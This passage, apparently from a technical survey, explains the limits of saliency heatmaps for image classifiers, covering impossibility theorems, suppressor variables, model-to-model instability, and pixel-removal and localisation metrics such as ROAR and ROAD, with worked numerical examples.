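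Applied to heatmaps, this test would avoid one difficulty of the scrambling tests, because it compares how well the maps fit their networks rather than how similar the maps look. A perfectly faithful method would describe a random network as accurately as a trained one, so $T$ would be high for both and the p-value would be large. A large p-value would therefore not count against the method, and would mean only that the good fit isn't specific to the trained network.

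*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers it a more fundamental problem that several incompatible explanations may fit the same behaviour equally well. Correcting for chance cannot remove this problem. The paper's example is a system with two internal parts that both copy the input, and an output that is on if either part is on. A description that includes only one part predicts the output perfectly, whichever part it includes. Larger samples don't help to decide between the two descriptions, but an experiment that sets one part at a time to a chosen value does. The car with two headlights has the same structure, and there too the result depends on which changes one considers. Where the evidence cannot settle the matter, the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit.

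One objection is that these faults belong to particular methods and better methods will fix them. The paper's reply is that most fixes so far have been statistical remedies, introduced case by case. That seems fair for probes but less so for Grad-CAM, whose flaw on some networks is algebraic. Draelos and Carin repaired it by changing a step of the formula, which they could not have identified by testing against random copies, however many they used.

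### Small changes to the image, large changes to the map

Heatmaps can also change when the input changes in ways that don't affect the model's prediction. Taimeskhanov and colleagues summarise two early studies of this. Kindermans and colleagues (2017) added a constant to the input without changing the prediction, and many methods gave incorrect importance scores. Ghorbani and colleagues (2019) found that alterations too faint to notice could change the heatmap while the predicted label stayed the same.

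A linear model shows how the constant shift can change a heatmap. Suppose one model computes the score $\sum_i w_i x_i$, and a second subtracts a constant $c$ from every pixel before computing the same sum. If the second model's images are all brighter by $c$, the two models always give the same score. With a black baseline, however, Integrated Gradients assigns pixel $i$ the value $w_i x_i$ in the first model and $w_i (x_i + c)$ in the second. The plain gradient is $w_i$ in both. The Integrated Gradients values differ because the black baseline is meant to represent missing input, but a pixel adds nothing to the second model's score when its value is $c$, a shade of grey. Raising the second model's baseline by $c$ restores the original values.

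The alterations found by Ghorbani and colleagues are harder to dismiss, though they do not prove that the maps were wrong. A deep network's gradient can differ sharply between two nearly identical images with the same label, and a gradient map may be exact for both. But if an invisible change to a photograph would have moved the bright region from the beak to the branch, the map is of little use for supporting a general statement, such as that the model recognises this species by its beak.

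Heatmaps from LIME, RISE and KernelSHAP (a sampling-based way to estimate SHAP values) also vary because each method draws a random selection of masked images. Sarpong and Commey trace the instability of these maps to the distribution from which the methods draw. Running the same method several times on one image gives an idea of this variation but does not reveal errors that every run shares. People can also deliberately alter heatmaps without changing the model's predictions, so it is important to know who produced a map and whether someone else can reproduce it.

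## What can be concluded from a heatmap that is computed correctly?

Even if a heatmap's formula suits the network, its sampling is exact, and nobody has tampered with it, a user still has to infer from its numbers how the model behaves. For instance, the user might infer that the score would change if a mark in the corner looked different. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that, for SHAP and Integrated Gradients, such inferences can be no better than guessing unless the user knows something more about the model.

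### The user's question as a test

The theorem concerns the model's behaviour near one image. For example, a hospital may want to know whether a classifier's score for a disease depends on a watermark in an X-ray. To state such a question formally, the user picks a feature $j$, such as a pixel, and a distance $\delta$, and asks how the score changes when the feature's value changes by up to $\delta$ and all other features stay the same.

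Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis could be that the score stays constant, and the alternative that it changes in some definite way. The user sees only the attributions $\Phi(f)$ and rejects the null hypothesis with probability $h(\Phi(f))$. Two numbers measure how good the decision rule $h$ is:

$$\text{Spec} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal F_0} \big[1 - h(\Phi(f))\big], \qquad \text{Sens} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal F_1} h(\Phi(f))$$

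Here $\mathcal F_0$ contains the models for which the null hypothesis is true, $\mathcal F_1$ contains those for which the alternative is true, and "inf" means the worst case. Specificity is the lowest probability of correctly keeping the null hypothesis, and sensitivity is the lowest probability of correctly rejecting it. A perfect rule scores 1 on both. Someone who ignores the heatmap and rejects the null hypothesis 30% of the time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3, and the two add up to 1 whatever percentage the guesser uses.

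The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

- **Completeness**, already mentioned for Integrated Gradients: the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, or to $f(x)$ minus the average score if there are many baseline inputs.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, then feature $j$ gets the attribution it would get if $f_j$ were the whole model.

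SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients for sufficiently smooth models. For any such method and any decision rule, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

$$\text{Spec} + \text{Sens} \le 1$$

In the worst case, then, no way of reading the attributions beats guessing. The proof assumes that the feature can vary around its present value and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the distance $\delta$. Bilodeau and colleagues judge that a black baseline is far enough from most pixels of interest. The proof also assumes that the possible models include functions that behave in either of the two ways near the image and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks compute piecewise linear functions, and a network of moderate size can represent the ones the proof requires.

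### Same attribution, different behaviour

The proof constructs models that have the same attribution but differ in the behaviour the user is asking about. Linearity reduces the problem to one feature at a time. For a model with a single feature, completeness then fixes the attribution as $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference between the scores at the image and at the baseline. The attribution is therefore the same however the score varies between those two points.

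Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the baseline is black, and the question is about brightness values between 0.7 and 0.9. In each of the four models below, the score changes linearly between the values in the table.

| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 0.7 | Score at 0.8 | Score at 0.9 | Attribution | Effect of brightening the pixel slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Score rises |
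| B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Score falls |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No change |
| D | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | Score rises |

Models A, B and C produce the same heatmap value, so the map doesn't show whether brightening the pixel would raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged. Models A and D behave identically near the image but have different attributions. A positive attribution therefore doesn't show that increasing the feature would raise the score, and an attribution of zero doesn't show that the feature has no effect on it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that did draw such a conclusion, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that an entry requirement had no effect on the trial's result.

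The theorem also holds for any set of features, so grouping pixels does not avoid the problem. It describes the worst case, which a trained network may not be, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages over a family of very simple models, $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. The sign of the attribution at $x = 1$ disagreed with the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time. For example, let $n = 2$ and $a = 1$, and let the baseline inputs have an average of 0 and an average square of 0.6. The slope at 1 is $2 - 1 = 1$, so increasing $x$ raises the score. But the attribution, which is the score at 1 minus the average baseline score, is negative: $0 - 0.6 = -0.6$.

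The theorem doesn't apply to many heatmap methods. In the headlight example, the values from the plain gradient, occlusion and RISE did not add up to the rise in the score, so none of the three is complete. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) proves that the scores from its method for language models are neither complete nor linear, since adding the same constant to all of them changes nothing in the computation. Methods that the theorem doesn't cover may still answer the user's question incorrectly.

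### Eight datasets

Training might produce only models on which the methods work, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested the methods on networks trained on real data. They used five tabular datasets, on subjects such as wine and credit approval, and three datasets of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and everyday objects (CIFAR-10). They trained ten networks on each dataset. The image networks averaged 99% accuracy on MNIST, 90% on Fashion-MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10.

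For 20 test examples per dataset, the researchers changed one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range in either direction and recorded the output. For images, the features were single pixels, and they tested a sample of ten instead of every pixel. The researchers used these measurements to determine whether raising the feature increases the output more than lowering it does, and whether the output is unusually sensitive to the feature. They then tried to predict both results from the attributions, using 40 different thresholds.

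SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, did much better than guessing on some tables but not others. On the images, all the methods were comparable to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on tables are often simple enough for a gradient to describe them well. They found similar results when they changed features by 1% to 50% of their range.

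The experiment is limited evidence about heatmaps because it made small changes to single pixels, which barely alter a photograph, while people read heatmaps by region. It did not test whether covering a bright patch affects the score more than covering a dark one. SHAP was also at a disadvantage on images, because the software estimated its values by blocking out groups of pixels and the test then changed pixels one by one. The results do count against using these maps to predict the effect of editing a particular pixel.

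### What further assumptions add

Linear models are an exception, because most attribution methods identify their behaviour correctly. Very small changes are another exception if the method is the plain gradient. The gradient is the rate at which the score changes, so there is always some distance within which it correctly tells a sensitive feature from an insensitive one. In the table above, for example, the gradients of models A, B and C at 0.8 are 1, −1 and 0. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have no such guarantee, however small the change, because they still depend on the score at a distant baseline. But the gradient doesn't show how small the change must be, and in the image experiment even 1% of a pixel's range was apparently too much.

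A user who already knows more about the model can conclude more from a heatmap. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) work out how much in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*. They start with the set $\mathcal F$ of all models the user considers possible. Learning the model's prediction at $x_0$ narrows the set to $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$, and learning the explanation narrows it further to $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$. They call an explanation informative if this second narrowing reduces the ways the remaining models could label a random sample of other inputs.

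By this standard a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function. It becomes informative once the user knows that the model's gradients and curvature are small enough. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the score has a slope of 2 in some direction and its curvature never exceeds 4. A step of length $d$ then raises the score by at least

$$2d - \tfrac{4}{2}d^2 = 2d(1 - d)$$

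so every step shorter than 1 is certain to raise it. Without a limit on curvature, the score could turn downwards immediately after $x_0$. SHAP follows the same pattern for decision trees, which classify an input through a sequence of yes-or-no questions. SHAP values are uninformative for trees of unlimited depth and informative for sufficiently shallow ones.

Günther and colleagues extend their negative results to any finite number of explanations, so collecting more heatmaps doesn't replace knowledge about the model. Not all such knowledge helps. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that their theorem still holds when there is a limit on how steep the model can be, because their counterexamples don't need steep slopes. Günther and colleagues prove their results for tabular data and leave images to future work. To apply those results to an image classifier, a user would first have to establish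 the limits on its gradients and curvature by some other means. For the watermark in the X-ray, it is usually simpler to alter the watermark and run the classifier again.

### Features that matter to the model and not to the label

A different mistake is possible even with a linear model, where the attributions describe the function exactly. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give an example with a label $Y$ and two features. The feature $X_2$ is independent of the label. The feature $X_1$ contains the label mixed with $X_2$:

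$$X_1 = Y - X_2$$

The best model adds the two features, because $X_1 + X_2 = Y$. Suppose that $Y = 1$ and $X_2 = 3$. Then $X_1 = -2$, and the model correctly returns $-2 + 3 = 1$. Changing $X_2$ to 0 while keeping $X_1$ fixed lowers the output to −2. With a baseline of zeros, both Integrated Gradients and SHAP attribute 3 to $X_2$ and −2 to $X_1$, so the feature that contains no information about the label gets the larger attribution.

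Statisticians call a feature like $X_2$ a suppressor variable. It cannot predict the label on its own, but it helps the model cancel noise in another feature. Haufe and colleagues suggest that lighting, weather and objects that partly hide the target could act as suppressors in photographs. A hypothetical classifier might tell ripe fruit from unripe by the brightness of the skin, in a room where the light keeps changing. The brightness of a white wall behind the fruit varies with the light, so a good model subtracts it from the brightness of the fruit. The wall would be prominent on a heatmap. A developer could easily mistake it for a shortcut, a background cue that happens to go with one of the labels, even though the wall alone gives no information about ripeness.

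Suppressors can receive a lot of weight when the cancellation is only partial. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analysed an informative feature and a suppressor whose noise has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The weights of the best linear classifier have the ratio

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

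With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.5, the suppressor's weight is 63% as large as the informative feature's and has the opposite sign. Above a correlation of about 0.79, the suppressor's weight is larger in magnitude.

Haufe and colleagues propose that attribution methods should have the statistical association property. A method has it if every feature with a non-zero attribution is statistically associated with the label:

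$$e_j \ne 0 \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y$$

where $e_j$ is the attribution of feature $j$ and $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of". Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME, SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation all lack this property. Removal tests don't expose the problem, since deleting $X_2$ really does make the model's predictions worse. A map that highlights $X_2$ will therefore look faithful in such a test.

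The map is arguably faithful, because the output does change when $X_2$ changes. The error is to conclude from this dependence that $X_2$ carries information about the label. Formulas that never use the true label cannot distinguish informative features from suppressors.

The reply is right about the function, but it doesn't solve the user's problem. Haufe and colleagues argue that the reasons people give for using attributions, such as finding faults in a model or discovering new relationships in data, do require the statistical association property. A developer who sees a bright wall in the heatmap wants to know whether the model relies on a shortcut, and that depends on how the photographs were taken. The wall would be a shortcut if most of the ripe fruit had been photographed in front of a white wall, but it is a suppressor if it only reveals the light level. Both cases can produce the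 same weights and therefore the same heatmap. Association with the label doesn't settle the question either, because a shortcut such as a watermark is also associated with the label in the collected data.

Saying that the model "uses" the wall is also ambiguous. Haufe and colleagues note that a change in $X_2$ at its source would not change their model's output, because $X_1$ would shift by the same amount in the opposite direction. In the fruit example, a stronger lamp would brighten both wall and fruit and leave the classifier's output unchanged, but painting over the wall in the image file would change it. Occlusion, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all measure the effects of edits to the file, which can differ from the effects of changes in the scene.

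Some methods ignore suppressors. The Pattern method, which Haufe and others introduced for linear models, gives each feature its covariance with the model's output. In the example with $X_1$ and $X_2$, the output equals $Y$, which is independent of $X_2$, so the suppressor gets exactly zero. Later versions cover some non-linear models. However, a Pattern map would leave the wall dark, so a developer would get no warning that the classifier could fail in front of a black curtain. Which kind of map to use depends on whether the user wants to learn about the label or about how the model reacts to altered images.

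It is unclear how often suppressors distort the heatmaps of real classifiers. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) deliberately included suppressors in its simulations, and it acknowledges that their effect in practice is hard to estimate and may vary considerably between fields. The theory shows that a region can be bright even if it contains no information about the label, but not that this is the most likely explanation for any particular bright region.

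### Equally good models with different maps

An attribution that is correct for one model can be wrong for another trained on the same data. Suppose every car in a collection of photographs has two visible headlights. One classifier may rely on the left headlight and another on the right, with equal accuracy on these photographs. Researchers call a group of models with similar predictions or similar accuracy a Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

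Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turned this into a theorem about rankings of features by importance. They consider three properties. A ranking is faithful to a model if it places feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever $j$ has the higher attribution in that model. It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce. It is complete if it decides every pair of features without ties, which has nothing to do with the completeness in Bilodeau's theorem. Their condition, the Rashomon property, is that for any two features in a correlated group there are models $f$ and $f'$ with

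$$\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \varphi_k(f') > \varphi_j(f')$$

where $\varphi_j(f)$ is the overall importance of feature $j$ in model $f$. Under this condition no ranking can have all three properties. The proof takes a few lines. A complete ranking has to put one of the features first, say $j$. If the ranking is stable, $j$ also comes first for $f'$. But a ranking faithful to $f'$ has to put $k$ first, which is a contradiction. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

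Two models that disagree can't share one faithful ranking, so the theorem matters only to the extent that the Rashomon property is common. Caraker and colleagues argue that standard training will usually produce this property if two features are interchangeable. Swapping the roles of those features in a trained model gives an equally accurate model with the two attributions exchanged, and random choices during training can lead to either model.

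Their experiments show that correlation alone isn't enough to make features change places. They trained 50 models, each combining many decision trees, on measurements of breast tumours. Two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 changed places in 48% of comparisons between models, close to the 50% expected by chance. Two other features with a correlation of 0.82 changed places in only 2%, because one was clearly more important. Across all pairs of features, 37% changed places in more than a tenth of comparisons. Part of this variation came from using different test data for each model, and the share fell to 23% with a fixed test set. For 20 small neural networks, the share was 87%. Random error in estimating the SHAP values explained little of this, since repeated estimates for a single network gave 11%.

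These data are all tabular, and the result doesn't carry over to images in any simple way. Neighbouring pixels are usually strongly correlated, so their order of importance may well change from one training run to the next. Nobody would notice this on a heatmap, because both pixels would be in the same bright patch. The argument about swapping features also doesn't hold for arbitrary pixels. A convolutional network's filters depend on which pixels are next to each other, so a network with two distant pixels swapped is generally not a convolutional network of the same design.

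The argument does apply to some larger regions. If mirrored photographs are just as common as the originals, a network with mirrored filters is exactly as accurate as the first one, but a preference for the left headlight becomes a preference for the right. More generally, an object often has several parts that are each enough to identify it, and different training runs could produce networks that rely on different parts. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) likewise observes that image models can detect the same object from different pixels. Measuring how often the prominent regions of a heatmap move from one training run to another requires experiments on image classifiers. The closest experiment by Caraker and colleagues used attention weights in a small language model. When the model was fine-tuned with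 five different random seeds, 14.5% of adjacent word pairs changed places in more than a tenth of comparisons. They present this as preliminary evidence, not as an extension of the theorem.

The theorem is about importance averaged over a dataset, while a heatmap covers a single image. This difference is less of an obstacle, because the short proof also applies to the regions of one photograph if two models rank them in opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues argue that, under an independence assumption, attributions for single inputs vary between models at least as much on average as attributions averaged over the dataset.

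Since the three properties can't all hold, a user has to choose which one to give up. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over many trained models and reporting interchangeable features as tied. This can take a lot of computing, since averages over 25 models still disagreed about the order of the two measures of tumour size 30% of the time. The average also describes what a training procedure tends to produce, which may differ from what the one classifier installed in a hospital has learned. Rawal and colleagues take the opposite view of stability. They argue that explanations should differ between models that work differently, because the differences can help people choose among equally accurate models. This is the better aim for someone checking a particular classifier, but it means that a heatmap made before retraining is no evidence about the new version, even if the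 accuracy hasn't changed.

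## How are heatmaps scored, and what goes wrong when pixels are removed?

Researchers score heatmaps in two main ways. They remove parts of the image that the map marks as important and record how the class score changes, or they compare the map with a person's outline of the object. Neither method checks the map against a correct one because, as Sarpong and Commey point out, no ground-truth attribution exists.

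### Removing pixels in order

Petsiuk and colleagues, who devised RISE, also popularised the two most common tests. Deletion removes pixels in order of importance, starting with the highest values on the map, and tracks the class score $p(t)$ as the removed share $t$ of the image grows. If the map is faithful, the score should fall quickly, so a small area under the curve is good:

$$D = \int_0^1 p(t)\,dt$$

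Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and restores pixels in the same order. Here a large area is good.

Suppose a photograph of a cow is divided into four patches, and two heatmaps rank the patches in opposite orders. The probabilities of "cow" below are invented.

| Share removed | Map A: head, body, grass, sky | Map B: sky, grass, body, head |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
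| 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 100% | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The trapezoidal rule, which joins the points with straight lines, gives

$$D_A = 0.25\,\big(\tfrac{0.9}{2} + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 + \tfrac{0.1}{2}\big) = 0.325, \qquad D_B = 0.55$$

so Map A wins. Its insertion curve needs no further measurements. Restoring the head to a blank image gives the same picture as removing everything else, which is the 75% row for Map B. Map A's insertion curve is therefore Map B's deletion curve read backwards, with an area of 0.55. In general, insertion is the same test as removing the least important pixels first, provided that both use the same replacement. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses the second form, removing up to 90% of the pixels from the bottom of the ranking upwards, and counts a high area as good.

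An older metric, the area over the perturbation curve, averages the falls in the score. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, give it as

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=1}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \Big\rangle$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ of $L$ removal steps and the angle brackets stand for the average over all images. Map A gets $(0.4 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.8)/5 = 0.54$ and Map B gets 0.36. This time the higher number is better. *Learn to Rank* (2026) also tracks the share of images that the model still classifies correctly, and reports the insertion area minus the deletion area as a combined score.

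All these tests have to replace the removed pixels with something. *What Pixels Are Enough?* uses the average colour. *FRInGe* (2026) uses a blurred copy of the image, made by averaging over windows about a tenth of the image wide. It also rescales each curve using the scores for the original and blurred images. Tomsett and colleagues tried both the average colour and random colours, and note that most earlier papers did not explain their choice of replacement.

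### Predicting the size of the change

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the pixels. Other metrics also use the values on the map. Faithfulness correlation replaces one pixel at a time and correlates the attributions with the measured falls in the score:

$$F = \rho(R, \Delta), \qquad \Delta_i = f(x) - f(x_i)$$

Here $R_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$, $x_i$ is the image with only that pixel replaced, and $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation. The result is averaged over images. In the two-headlight example, one headlight is enough for the model to give a full score, so removing either one alone leaves the score unchanged. All the $\Delta_i$ are then 0, and the correlation is undefined.

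Infidelity can also cover the removal of several pixels together. Sarpong and Commey define it as

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb E_I\Big[\big(I^\top \phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

where $I$ is a random change subtracted from the image. The term $I^\top\phi$ is the fall in the score that the attributions $\phi$ predict, and the term after it is the actual fall. Lower is better.

The winner depends on which changes the tester draws. If the tester always removes one headlight, the actual fall is 0, so attributions of $(0, 0)$ are perfect and $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ has an infidelity of $\tfrac14$. If the tester always removes both, the fall is 1, so $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ is perfect and $(0, 0)$ has an infidelity of 1. The best attributions for a given choice of changes have a formula:

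$$\phi^* = \mathbb E[II^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb E\big[I\,(f(x) - f(x - I))\big]$$

If the three possible removals (left headlight, right headlight or both) are equally likely, the pair of scores with the lowest infidelity is $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13)$. The plain gradient, occlusion, Integrated Gradients, the Shapley value and RISE do not give this pair. The lowest infidelity is still $\tfrac19$, because no pair of scores predicts all three results.

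Average drop, a metric that came with the method Grad-CAM++, keeps the highlighted parts and darkens the rest. With the map $M$ scaled to run from 0 to 1, the usual formula is

$$\mathrm{AD} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\max\big(0,\; f(x_n) - f(x_n \odot M_n)\big)}{f(x_n)}$$

If the probability of "cow" falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the drop is 33%, and lower is better. A map with the value 1 everywhere leaves the image unchanged, so it gets a perfect 0 even though it doesn't show which parts matter. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) stopped reporting average drop in *SVD-Fusion CAM* because earlier work had found it flawed.

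### Scoring against an outline

Localisation metrics compare the map with a box or mask $B$ that people have drawn around the object. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues use three:

- **Pointing game:** the share of images in which the brightest point of the map lies inside $B$.
- **Energy-based pointing game:** the share of the map's total brightness that lies inside $B$.
- **Intersection over union (IoU):** the overlap $|T \cap B| / |T \cup B|$, where $T$ contains the pixels with at least half the maximum brightness.

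They also divide the energy-based score by the share of the image that $B$ occupies and call the result lift. If a tumour covers 4% of a scan and contains 8% of the heatmap's brightness, the lift is 2. A uniform heatmap has a lift of 1.

None of these formulas includes the class score. For the cattle classifier that responds to grass, they would give a faithful map a low mark and an unfaithful map that highlights the cow a high one. Localisation metrics therefore measure plausibility. They can be evidence of faithfulness only if the tester already knows that the model relies on the object.

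Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues may have met this problem in their own data. They trained a classifier that recognised brain tumours on MRI scans with 97.9% accuracy, then compared its heatmaps with the tumour outlines. Their method's median lift was 4.20 for meningiomas but only 1.73 for gliomas, although the two tumour types covered similar shares of the image. Meningiomas have sharp margins, but gliomas grow into the surrounding tissue, which often swells, so the classifier may use signs outside a glioma's outline. If it does, a heatmap that accurately shows those signs will get a low score. The study did not test this explanation, for example by altering the surrounding tissue.

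A map can also score well while hardly depending on the classifier. In the same study, the LayerCAM method placed its brightest point inside the tumour on 30.7% of scans, more than any of the other existing methods. But when the researchers replaced the weights of the final classification layer with random numbers, its maps stayed almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Even maps made without using the model, such as a blob in the middle of the image, can get the top score in the pointing game.

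Object size also affects the scores. Pituitary tumours covered less than one cell of the coarse grid used to make most of the maps. Software places the brightest point at the centre of a cell, so whether it fell inside such a tumour depended largely on how the tumour lined up with the grid. Grad-CAM++'s brightest point fell inside 0.7% of these tumours. When objects are large, diffuse maps score higher on IoU. In everyday photographs where objects filled 44% of the image on average, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' own maps had a median of 78% of their brightness inside the box, against 65% for Grad-CAM++, but their IoU was lower (26% against 43%).

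### Damage or lost evidence?

Deletion and its relatives need no outline, but a drop in the score can have more than one cause. In the cow example, removing the sky lowered the score from 0.9 to 0.8. The classifier may have used the sky, or the black rectangle left in its place may have lowered the score because the training data contained no photographs like that. The deletion curve looks the same in both cases. An image unlike anything in the training data is called an out-of-distribution input, and a model's output for it may be an artefact.

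Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for classification was still there. The first network therefore failed mainly because the altered photographs were unlike the ones it was trained on.

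The errors on damaged images can also lean towards particular classes. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, studied the bias that arises when people black out pixels to simulate missing information. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a classifier that correctly found a tumour on a brain scan, but changed its answer to "healthy" when the researchers blacked out irrelevant parts and left the tumour visible. Its errors generally leaned towards "healthy".

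This bias affects heatmaps as well as their scores, because occlusion, LIME, RISE and SHAP all run the model on altered images. If a method and a metric both use black squares, the same artefact can create a bright region on the map and then a steep fall in the deletion test, so the good score would not independently confirm the heatmap.

The fall does show that the classifier's output depends on whether the sky is black. But most users want to know what the classifier uses in ordinary photographs rather than how it reacts to black rectangles, so the replacement should have as little effect of its own as possible.

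### Retraining on the damaged images

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The tester computes a heatmap for every training and test image, replaces the pixels ranked most important with the average colour, and trains a new network on the altered training images. This network is therefore already familiar with the damage when it is tested. The lower its accuracy on the altered test images, the better the attribution method. ROAR scores only methods, so it cannot show whether a particular heatmap is faithful.

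The experiment tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three collections of photographs (ImageNet, birds and food), with 10% to 90% of the pixels removed and five training runs for each setting. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than removing pixels at random, and no better than an edge detector. The same methods had appeared to work when the model was not retrained. SmoothGrad, which averages heatmaps over noisy copies of the image, was also worse than random. Two variants, SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the values before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than random. Squaring alone gave only a small gain, and Hooker and colleagues could not explain the rest.

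After retraining, the network being tested is no longer the one that the heatmaps describe. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very probably informative for the original network too. Accuracy that does not fall is harder to interpret. Suppose a classifier recognises cars by the left headlight alone. A faithful heatmap marks that headlight, but once those pixels are removed, a new network can learn to use the right headlight, so accuracy stays high and the faithful heatmap scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues expect accuracy to fall suddenly when the last copy of such redundant information is removed, so they remove pixels in several stages.

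Their own demonstration on artificial data shows the difference even more clearly. Each example has 16 features:

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\varepsilon}{10}$$

The label depends only on whether $z$ is positive, and only four entries of $a$ are nonzero, so the other twelve features carry no information about the label. Hooker and colleagues tested what they regard as the worst possible ranking, which lists these twelve as the most important. When they removed features in that order without retraining a linear model, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until they began removing the informative features. They concluded that the test without retraining had failed.

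But all 16 features share the noise $\eta$, and a linear model can use the twelve uninformative ones, called suppressor variables, to cancel it in the other four. The original model depended on these variables, so the test without retraining produced a reasonable result about the model. ROAR correctly showed which features carried information about the label. A developer who wants to know which pixels an installed classifier depends on needs the first kind of result, even though ROAR avoids the out-of-distribution problem.

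### A leak through the shape of the holes

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) identified a separate fault in ROAR. Suppose the label is the side of the image that contains an object. A good heatmap marks the object, and ROAR covers it with a flat colour. The new network can still get the right answer from the position of the flat patch, so the good heatmap receives a bad score.

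Rong and colleagues express this in terms of mutual information, written $I(\cdot\,;\cdot)$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask of removed pixels and $x'$ the damaged image, then

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

The left side limits how accurate the new network can become. The first term on the right is the information in the surviving pixels, which the test is supposed to measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask. The third is the information the mask would add to the damaged image. When a fixed colour fills the holes, the mask is already visible in the image, so the third term is close to zero and barely offsets the second.

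Rong and colleagues tested how much the shapes reveal by training a network to sort the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into their ten classes using only the masks, without any pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy with one method's masks, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

To fix this, they fill in the missing pixels less conspicuously. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of $\tfrac16$ for each direct neighbour and $\tfrac1{12}$ for each diagonal one, plus a little random noise. If the direct neighbours have a brightness of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the pixel gets $\tfrac46 \times 0.6 + \tfrac4{12} \times 0.3 = 0.5$ before the noise. When neighbours are also missing, a program solves the equations for all the missing pixels together.

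This filling made the tests agree much better. When removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first gave unrelated rankings of eight attribution methods, with a rank correlation of −0.01. The new filling raised it to 0.61. When the most important pixels were removed first, the new filling also raised the correlation between rankings with and without retraining from 0.15 to 0.84. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining and called the resulting test ROAD, for "remove and debias". Evaluating one method took 33 seconds instead of more than an hour.

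Agreement between tests doesn't prove that they measure the right thing, since they can share a bias. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found such a bias in both ROAR and ROAD. They blurred finished heatmaps without using the model or the image, so the blurring couldn't add information about the model. In 81 comparisons across three datasets, a Gaussian blur still improved the ROAR score 76 times and the ROAD score 78 times, although some gains were small and the results for Grad-CAM were inconclusive.

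Blurring can make a heatmap more accurate, because averaging neighbouring values can reduce noise. But Song and colleagues also ran ROAR on bird photographs without using a heatmap to choose which pixels to remove. Accuracy was 71% after removing half the pixels at random and 28% after removing one random rectangle of the same area. A rectangle can hide a whole bird, while scattered holes leave enough of the image to fill in the rest. A method can therefore score better in these tests simply by producing compact blobs.

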